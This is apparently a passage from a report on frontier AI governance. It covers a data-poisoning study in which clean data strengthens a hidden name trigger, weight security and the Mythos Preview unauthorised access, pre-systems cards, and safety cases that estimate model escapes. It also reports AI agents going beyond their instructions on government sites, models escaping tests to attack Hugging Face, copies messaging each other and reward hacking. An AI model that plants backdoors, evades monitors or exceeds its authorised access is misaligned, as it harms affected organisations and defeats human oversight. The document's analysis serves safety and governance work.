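In their main experiment, they told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these included, the trained copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the user's name was Michael, and never answered in German for anyone else.

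In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so training can't separate them and mostly links German to the number task. This link doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, so only the name can explain the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a small statistical model. The share of the behaviour that transfers is

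L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how readily the model links the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. The researchers picked the constants to illustrate the idea, so the similarity to the measured 72% proves nothing, but the formula makes it clear why clean data can help an attacker.

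The effect was smaller for more worrying behaviour. In one experiment, a model was trained on examples of reward hacking, paired with an instruction that asked for it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate barely changed.

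The models were small, and the language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on data the researchers had built for the purpose. Unrelated clean data had much less effect and often none. Nobody knows whether this happens by accident in a frontier model's far more varied data.

Even so, the finding shows that a common check on suppliers can fail. A developer can train a small model on a purchased dataset, see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own clean data. Reading the examples wouldn't help, because they are only lists of numbers. Developers should test models trained on the final mixture as well as on each part, although a test will miss a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

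### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its limited release. The same day, a few people in a private online forum began using the model without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, and Fortune (2026) identified the forum as a Discord chat.

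The group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* adds that the group located the model by studying how Anthropic had set up earlier ones. They apparently didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for hacking. Much of the public account depends on this one anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

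Nobody reported that the group had taken the weights. They were using the model on somebody else's machines, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. With a copy of the weights, they could have kept Mythos Preview permanently and passed it on. The incident was still a serious failure, because vetting users was the main protection for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The vetting failed on the first day, and apparently nobody stopped the group for two weeks.

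Two leaks had preceded the incident with the contractor's login. In March a wrongly configured content management system, the software behind a company's website, made information about Mythos Preview public before Anthropic intended. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats all three incidents as evidence of weak basic security at Anthropic. That seems fair for the contractor's login. The March leaks are weaker evidence about the security of the weights, since a company can protect its most valuable files more carefully than its website. But the leaks were still elementary mistakes of the kind a determined attacker looks for.

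### Defences, and when to put them in place

Much of the standard advice is ordinary computer security. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, recommends giving people and programs only the access they need, encrypting weights, testing defences with simulated attacks, and preparing for incidents. The brief also refers companies to SP 800-218A, which extends guidance on secure software development from NIST, the US standards agency, to generative AI and foundation models. RAND puts compliance with the parent guidance, SP 800-218, at SL2, which is necessary but far from enough to stop a state.

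Developers need security controls from the start, because a half-trained checkpoint can already be worth stealing and some defences take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues focus their first draft on buildings, hardware and organisational skills that a company can't add quickly. For example, chip makers take years to design new security features, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

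*Simulated break-ins.* In a penetration test, hired experts try to get into the company's systems. For SL3, RAND suggests an elite outside team that can see the designs and code and also plays the part of a dishonest employee. The Forum recommends reviewing systems before their first deployment, after significant changes and periodically. Weights can be stolen well before release, so the developer should fix serious flaws before the first valuable checkpoint exists.

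Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. They are cheap and bring in people the company would never have hired. They work best on systems that outsiders can reach, and the cluster that holds the model weights usually isn't one of them.

*Checks on data.* Google lists reviewing training data for signs of tampering as a possible measure at level 2+. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening and human review. They admit that the best available screening is not adequate against a sophisticated attacker. Developers should therefore also record where each dataset came from and which checkpoints trained on it. If someone later finds poisoned data, the record shows how far to roll back the model.

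*Encryption.* Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to keep the decrypted weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chips don't yet meet the needs of SL5. The protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

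Because model weights are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the hardware that holds them. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, giving security staff a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, possibly because it also limits how many people can use the model. One megabyte per second carries roughly 250,000 tokens per second, enough for about 5,000 people reading answers at 50 tokens per second. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a product with millions of users.

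*Approval by several people.* RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a few dozen at most, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving in to a bribe, a threat or temptation (an invented figure). The table gives the yearly chance that enough people give in to make a theft possible.

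| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Requiring a second approval for 200 people gives about as much protection as cutting the number to 20, and is much less disruptive. But the second column is optimistic because it assumes that people give in independently, while a spy agency that knows the rule will try to recruit two. A busy colleague may also approve requests without reading them.

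OpenAI combines most of these measures. It lists encryption, approval by several people, screening and training of staff, restricted outgoing connections, penetration tests, and outside audits for two widely used security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The audits are useful evidence that controls exist and that staff follow them, but they don't show which attackers the controls would stop, which is what an outsider would most like to know. The attack on Hugging Face started in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

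### What strict security costs researchers

In a draft on SL5 security, Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated systems that hold the weights and run only approved code, inside a wider network with no outside connection. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted disks. These constraints could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, which they treat as an open problem.

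Google repeatedly cites harm to innovation as a reason to avoid higher security levels. It also argues that strict security has limited value for society unless the whole field adopts it. That argument is good when many companies have equally capable models, because a thief would target the least secure company, but poor when one model is months ahead of all others, because there is only one company to steal it from.

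It is uncertain how much isolated networks would slow developers down, because hardly anyone has tried them. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that they were feasible within one or two years, but it built prototypes, mainly to measure the slowdown. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, although it had put little work into the corresponding physical security. The roadmap doesn't estimate the lost productivity, though an estimate would be very useful to other developers.

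Companies can reduce the burden of these protections. RAND notes that researchers can do much of their work through an interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released, and protecting them at roughly SL4. These are often the models most worth stealing, and they don't have to serve millions of customers. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare now so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems the most sensible approach, because the buildings and chips take years to prepare, while companies can put off the daily inconvenience until a model justifies it.

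Governments may have to help AI companies with security. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to guard against the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States.

Another objection is that a rival may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation, and proposes a separate set of five levels. A company that secures its weights can still lose its lead if a rival steals this know-how. But a rival with only the know-how still has to find the data and computing power and spend months training. Stolen weights are ready to use, so it makes sense to protect them first.

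### Security and outside scrutiny

Strict security also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's work. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its defences. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public list of weaknesses would help thieves. But a company can give the same reason to hide poor security, and the public can't tell when this is happening.

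The Mythos Preview incident makes this conflict worse, because the login came from a contractor that evaluates models. A better response would be to bring evaluators inside, on the company's machines and under the same rules as employees, so that no outside firm has to protect a login. Giving them less access instead would be a mistake. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in this way and plans to publish, by 15 December, a proposal on government support for them.

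The same people could help address companies' secrecy about their security. An assessor with full access could test a company's defences, report any flaws to it privately, and publish only which of RAND's security levels it had reached. Customers and governments would learn much more than any company now tells them, with little revealed to attackers.

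## Plans and safety arguments written before training

The fourth practice on the Partnership on AI's list is to write down the plan before development begins, in a document called a pre-systems card. Without a written plan, an assessor who joins a company in the middle of a training run can see what the staff are doing but can't know what they originally intended.

### What goes into the card

Under the baseline in Partnership on AI's checklist, the developer writes a card before research begins. The card covers how the company will manage the quality of its work, its intended approach to training data, its planned tests and safety evaluations, its responsible AI practices, and the development team. The developer submits the card to regulators where they require it and updates the plans as the work goes on.

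The recommended part adds a review by independent experts and a written safety case, which explains why the model is safe enough to develop.

The baseline has two gaps. The card's stated purpose is to disclose plans, but a developer can meet the baseline without showing the card to outsiders, unless a regulator asks for it. The baseline also doesn't require the card to specify which results would stop the work or name the person who would stop it, and a useful card needs both. Without them, a developer could get alarming results on every planned test and carry on without departing from its card.

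### Cards, frameworks and how they differ

The names of these documents are easy to mix up. The main difference is when the developer writes them.

| Document | When the developer writes it | What it covers | What the developer can commit to in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before any particular model | All the company's frontier models | General rules, such as stronger security above a capability threshold |
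| Pre-systems card | Before work on one model begins | One planned model | Particular tests, dates and limits for that model |
| Model card | When the model is finished | One finished model | Nothing about its development, which is over |
| System card | At release | A finished model and the safeguards around it | Conduct after release, such as monitoring |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is a typical model card. It states that xAI first trained the model on general-purpose data, and reports safety tests that the company ran before release. By the time a company writes a card like this, it knows the results and can choose which ones to emphasise. Medical researchers register their trials in advance to prevent this, and a pre-systems card would do the same for a training run.

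A safety framework is also written before training, but it is too general to replace the card. METR found that the policies in its original comparison included conditions for halting development and typically called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. However, "during training" could mean any day in several months. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which uses definitions from Californian and EU law, is narrower. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some it uses internally, so it does not cover a run that is still being planned.

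### A card for an invented run

Everything in this card is invented. For simplicity, it covers only the reinforcement learning stage, although a full card would start before pretraining.

| Field | Entry on 25 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Run | 1 February to 31 May (120 days) on 10,000 chips |
| Data | 400 sets of practice tasks, 100 of them from suppliers; staff check each set for reward hacking before using it |
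| Team | 60 researchers under Piotr Lis, head of training |
| Forecast | The final model completes 15–30% of 200 hacking exercises; the starting model completes 10% |
| Tests | All 200 exercises on days 30, 60, 90 and 120, in a sealed and monitored environment |
| Results that stop the run | A measured score above 35%, or any copy of the model reaching the internet |
| Reason for the 35% limit | The security team has prepared the company's network for a model of that ability |
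| Decision-maker | Ruth Hallam, head of safety; only she can restart the run |
| Changes | Dated and signed, with the old wording left in place |

The stopping limit is a little above the forecast, so ordinary forecast errors won't halt the run. The reason for the limit is as important as the number, because a later reader can check whether the reason still applies. Hallam doesn't run the training, so a pause doesn't make her miss her own deadline.

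### The plan changes halfway

On day 45, the company receives another 10,000 chips and puts all of them on this run. The end date and the test dates stay the same. The amount of training, measured in chips multiplied by days, changes a great deal:

Planned: 10,000 × 120 = 1.2 million chip-days

Revised: (10,000 × 45) + (20,000 × 75) = 1.95 million chip-days

On day 83, the model passes the total amount of training that Lis had planned for the whole run. The next test is a week away, and the forecast of 15–30% no longer applies because it was for a smaller run. The amount of training between tests has also doubled, from 300,000 to 600,000 chip-days. Anyone who compares the new plan with the card can work this out in a few minutes. Making a new forecast and testing every 15 days instead of every 30 would fix these problems. It would have been better to schedule the tests by amount of training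 from the start, with the dates as estimates.

Suppose nobody does this, and on day 90 the model completes 76 of the 200 exercises, or 38%. Hallam stops the run. Lis asks her to raise the limit to 45% and gives two reasons.

His first reason is that 200 exercises give only a rough measurement. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 45%, so he is right that it might be below the limit. But it could just as well be far above the limit, and the card's limit applies to the measured score, so this argument doesn't apply.

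His second reason, that the security team has strengthened the network since January, is better because the limit depended on the state of the network. Hallam should order a new simulated break-in and raise the limit only if the network withstands it. Her signed entry in the card would then show when the limit changed and why.

Without a card written before training, outsiders would see only the system card, which might report a final score of 41% and describe the safeguards as adequate. They would not learn that the company had expected at most 30%, or that it had raised its limit after seeing the result.

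### How a safety case works

A card lists what the developer will do, and a safety case is the argument that those measures are enough. The method comes from industries where an accident can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings now use it too.

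A safety case has four parts. For the invented run, they might look like this:

- **Claim:** the chance that this run leads to a break-in at another organisation is below 1%.
- **Argument:** the model will rarely try to leave its sealed environment, the environment will stop nearly all attempts, and the monitor will stop most of the rest before they do harm.
- **Evidence:** the number of attempts in a smaller run, the results of a simulated break-in, and the monitor's record on replays of past incidents.
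- **Setting:** these tasks, this cluster, 10,000 chips, and a model that scores no more than 35% on the hacking exercises.

Reviewers can use the argument to check whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose the model will attempt 20 million tasks during the run, and in the smaller run it tried to escape the environment once in every 100,000 tasks. That makes 200 expected attempts. If the environment stops 99% of them, 2 get through, and if the monitor stops 95% of those, the expected number of harmful escapes is 0.1. The chance of at least one is about 10%, which is ten times the claimed limit of 1%, even though each safeguard seems strong on its own.

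The expected number of escapes also depends on the setting. Even if the model behaved no worse, the extra chips on day 45 would raise the number of tasks to 32.5 million and the expected number of escapes to 0.16.

This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of a model can cooperate, as they did in OpenAI's tests. If one copy found a way out and told the others early in the run, the environment might stop almost none of the 200 attempts, and about 10 would get past the monitor. The safety case should therefore include evidence that copies can't communicate.

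Developers are sometimes tempted to leave out the argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Developers also need to explain why a model that fails a hacking test would fail in a real attack.

### Safe enough to train, safe enough to release

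In the last week of September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second such pause in three months, and that the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

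A safety case for training a model is not valid for releasing it, nor is the reverse true. A model too dangerous for the public may be safe enough to train in a well-guarded cluster, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has recognised the distinction for years. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz praised an early version of its safety policy for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. For Astra, OpenAI added a check between the two, which Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes as a mandatory evaluation of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) before wider use inside the company.

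Unlike a safety case for release, a safety case for training can't include tests of the finished model, so it needs other evidence. More of this evidence exists than one might expect.

Much of a safety argument written before training concerns the model's surroundings, which exist before the model does. Hired attackers can try to break out of the sealed environment, and staff can check the training tasks and test the monitor on past incidents. Developers can also run a smaller version first, as OpenAI did while its largest planned run was on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The Frontier Model Forum hopes that better automatic tests and training measurements will identify worrying models before a company invests heavily in assessing them.

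A developer writing a safety case before pretraining has only earlier models and forecasts as evidence, whereas before reinforcement learning it can also study the pretrained model. But a model in pretraining only predicts text and takes no actions, so the safety case for that stage can be mostly about theft and poisoned data.

Evidence gathered before training cannot establish how the finished model will behave. An honest safety case for training therefore holds only while the model stays below a stated level of ability. The tests on the pre-systems card then check whether the model is still below that level. If it is not, the developer no longer has a valid argument for continuing.

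### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training on 28 September 2026, the day it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability makes models more complex in unexpected ways.

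The fullest account of the process is by Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It works roughly as follows:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers training, containment and monitoring. It explains how staff will find and repair tasks that reward cheating, how they will seal and attack-test the environment, and how monitors will catch known kinds of bad behaviour.
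2. A colleague writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.
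5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.
6. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause by experiment. The company notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings once the investigation is over.

Staff also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use. IT Home (IT之家) adds in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or scoring another model's answers. This is valuable because a fault could otherwise spread to models that had no part in the original run.

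The automatic pause probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It is a remedy for alerts that nobody reads, and in June on-call staff did respond to the alert but wrongly let the evaluation continue. The fifth step is more promising, because the messages between copies, which began in May, would have undermined any safety case that assumed the copies worked alone. But somebody would have had to notice the connection. The attack also came out of an evaluation, and OpenAI proposes safety cases for training runs, so developers should write them for dangerous tests as well.

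Three vetoes also protect less than they seem to if all the reviewers rely on the same document. The dissenting report is therefore the most important of the six steps, because it is the reviewers' main source of reasons to say no.

The senior leaders responsible for a run are held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, though it could also tempt them to play down an incident. OpenAI said in September that it was implementing the recommendations and expected to keep changing them.

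### Has any developer published a card?

No developer appears to have published a pre-systems card under that name. Some documents with other names contain parts of one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, comes fairly close to a pre-systems card, which would list the tests for a training run, their dates and the results that would stop the run. The paper disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. It also mentioned a large training run that was on hold, but didn't give those details for it.

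In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage, from sealed environments during research to protection against misuse after release. Because it describes how the company works in general, it is more like a safety framework than a plan for one model.

The safety cases in OpenAI's new guidelines would contain much of what belongs in a card. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies will have access to them and auditors will get enough access to check them. OpenAI promises the public the findings after serious incidents, which is useful but too late to compare a plan with what happened.

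*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a forum post comparing companies' policies, quotes a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to a safety case, but it is not a plan because it covers risks the company has already dealt with.

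### Telling governments first

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in a requirement that companies give such documents to governments. At first a company would only notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, with the expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

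The trigger would be the amount of computing power used in training. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, five times his figure for GPT-4, and expects it to rise over time. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a company knows how much it will use before training starts, whereas it may discover the model's abilities only afterwards.

Belfield argues that this would add little work, because companies assess risks before expensive runs anyway, and only a few companies can do such runs, once or twice a year. The second half of this argument is now weaker. Anthropic released three generations of its leading model in five months of 2026, and much of a model's improvement can now come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A company might also avoid the threshold by dividing its training into several smaller runs. A regulator should therefore count all of a model's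 training, including that of the model it started from, and require a new notice when the total grows by a set amount.

If companies notified governments before training a model, governments would get the information while they could still use it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) gives the example of biological sequences in the training data, which would be a reason to test for dangerous biological abilities. A national cyber agency that knows about a training run can also help protect the data and the cluster from spies. If companies state in advance what capabilities and risks they predict, others can hold them accountable for those predictions.

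Notice alone achieves much less than approval, because it gives the government no power to object. It is still a sensible first step, because officials would need to read many ordinary plans before they could recognise a bad one, and it would be unwise to let them veto runs without that experience. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similarly gradual approach. It advises governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, to support outside experts who can assess them, and to consider using them later to check compliance with regulation.

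### Plans that go out of date

Frontier training changes from week to week, so a plan written in January may be wrong by March. If staff are still required to follow it, they may run useless tests or, more probably, ignore the plan.

This is a good objection to a fixed plan, but the Partnership on AI's version is meant to change. In the invented run, the most informative parts of the card were the differences between the January plan and what happened. Readers can see those differences only if the old wording stays visible. Updating the card also takes work, so a developer should limit it to a page or two of things that would matter if they changed.

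Feakins and colleagues criticize most of the AI literature for treating a safety case as an argument for deployment, written when the model is finished. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. By contrast, they write, AI safety cases tend to present a model as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end of development.

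OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism, since they require the argument before training continues. But Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that the stages of development affect each other too much to assess one at a time. Poisoned pretraining data, for example, could produce a backdoor that appears only in the finished product.

The best solution is probably a single document that the developer extends at each stage, with a separate decision each time because training and release need different claims. The reviewers who decide on release should still be able to see which assumptions the training team made and which turned out to be wrong.

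### Plans that help rivals

Competitors could learn from a complete card how much computing power a company plans to use, what kinds of data it has and when it expects to finish. Thieves could learn when the weights will be worth stealing. If only one company published its plans, it alone would face these risks.

But little of this information is needed to hold the company to its plan. The test dates, the results that would stop training and the decision-maker's name would hardly help anyone build a better model. A company could publish those and show the rest to a regulator or to independent experts, whom the Partnership on AI's guidance already mentions.

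The company could also delay publishing the card. Before training, it would send an auditor a hash of the card, a short fingerprint like those Wang's proposal uses for checkpoints. It would publish the card with the finished model, and anyone could check that the text matched the hash. The auditor should accept only one card per run, because otherwise a company could file ten different plans and reveal only the one that matched what happened. Each update would need its own dated hash. This would protect commercial secrets for the few months when they matter most, but it would not help people who want to object before training starts.

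### Arguments written by the people who benefit

The hardest problem is that the team writing a safety case usually wants the project to go ahead. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming a decision already made. They connect this to an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risk, throughout development. That is a good reply about method, but a team that wants to go ahead can gather evidence for months and still overlook whatever would delay its project.

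Approval of a safety case is weak evidence that a training run is safe if reviewers approve almost everything. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of planned runs are unsafe, and that reviewers approve 99% of the safe runs and 90% of the unsafe ones. An approved run would still have a 9.2% chance of being unsafe. If reviewers approved only 30% of the unsafe runs, that chance would fall to 3.3%. An outsider judging how much a company's safety cases show should therefore ask how often reviewers have rejected one or sent it back.

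Evidence from OpenAI suggests the worry is realistic. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the models escaped from their tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This is more direct evidence of commercial pressure than the general fears employees described to Axios. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

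Days after the guidelines appeared, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced that he had quit. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blames the company's culture, rather than a missing rule, for leaving too little room for care. If he is right, new paperwork will help only if people feel free to write unwelcome things in it. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should include evidence about the organisation, and that this evidence matters more as models become more capable.

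OpenAI's main remedy is the dissenting report. It resembles a "risk case", a document arguing that a system is dangerous, which some AI researchers want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A dissenting report is more modest, since its author only has to examine an existing argument and estimate the risk, so it seems well worth trying. Following the Frontier Model Forum's advice to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it would make the report stronger.

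The author of a dissenting report also has to be safe from reprisal. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. The three deny having leaked confidential information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they understood them. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

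The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who works on safety. But whoever was right, an employee asked to write a dissenting report will wonder what happened to the last person who disagreed, and may write a milder one. So at least some of the reports should come from outsiders whose jobs don't depend on the company. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. With that access, an evaluator could read the safety case, check its evidence against the company's records and write the dissenting report.

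## Who decides whether development continues

A dissenting report can lead to a training run being stopped only if it reaches someone with the power to stop it. The fifth practice on the Partnership on AI's list is to set up structures that give someone this power before they need it.

### Risk management and governance

Risk management is a cycle of four steps. Staff identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how harmful it would be, judge whether the company can accept the risk, and treat it by adding safeguards, changing the plan or stopping development. Then they start again, because the treatment may have failed and the model will have changed.

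Governance is the set of rules on who may decide whether development continues and who checks those decisions. A company can make good decisions under poor governance, or bad ones under good governance. OpenAI had identified a problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The governance question is whether the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue were the right people to decide.

Governance matters most at the third step. Staff can support the first two steps with tests and estimates, but tests cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. That depends partly on who would gain from continued development and who would be harmed.

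### Structures for saying no

The Partnership on AI's guidance names three kinds of structure: enterprise risk management, independent safety boards and ethics review.

Enterprise risk management means handling all of a company's serious risks in one process, with the results reported to top management. Companies mostly use it to protect themselves from problems such as fraud, lawsuits and failing suppliers. A frontier developer also has to include harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Otherwise, it would count the theft of a model only as lost revenue.

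An independent safety board reviews decisions and sits outside the chain of command of the team building the model. A committee of directors is more independent than a committee of employees, but it may still know only what employees tell it.

In an ethics review, people consider a project's effects on others before it goes ahead, as university committees do for experiments on human subjects. Even if it asks the same questions, a company panel that can only advise is much weaker than a university committee, which can refuse permission.

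During development, someone needs the power to stop a training run or a test, and the rules should specify who can restart it. The separate power to withhold a model from release, which the guidance also calls for, isn't enough, because a company can still train, test and internally use a model it never means to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What the companies' frameworks provide

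The leading companies set out some of these powers in their safety frameworks. The table lists the roles described in their 2025 policies. Anthropic, Google and Meta issued newer versions in 2026, and Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July.

| Company | What triggers a decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model may have reached the "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous ability | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee |
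| Anthropic | A model reaches or nears a capability threshold | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; an outside trust can appoint most of its members |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests show a model nearing a critical capability level | Staff who prepare the response plan | Internal governance councils | Google's senior management |
| Meta | A model might make a listed catastrophe possible | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Meta's senior management |

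At all four companies, employees make the first decision. OpenAI and Anthropic each also have a body that is somewhat independent of management. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. But the trust's main power is to choose directors, which is too slow to stop a training run that has gone wrong overnight.

The policies also differ in what must happen to a model that is still in development. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development at their highest risk level until they had suitable safeguards. Google's policy focused on securing the weights and reviewing a model before wide use. Anthropic had also committed to pausing, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company softened that commitment in February.

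According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described in it. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, so it went through its first real pauses under rules it already considered out of date.

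### OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model meets this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a model rated High may still be able to break into a real company.

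"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger because it requires the company to act on preliminary evidence. Proof that a model can attack hardened systems may come only when it attacks one. OpenAI also acted quickly, announcing its conclusion the day after reaching it and within days of the test results. It told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

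What followed was a series of partial pauses.

| Evidence | What stopped | For how long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | A limited version returned "fairly quickly" | A separate check of each kind of work |
| Astra possibly at Critical, 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August | Moving the work to more secure environments |
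| Both of the above | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tougher environments, attack tests and wider monitoring |
| Both of the above | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
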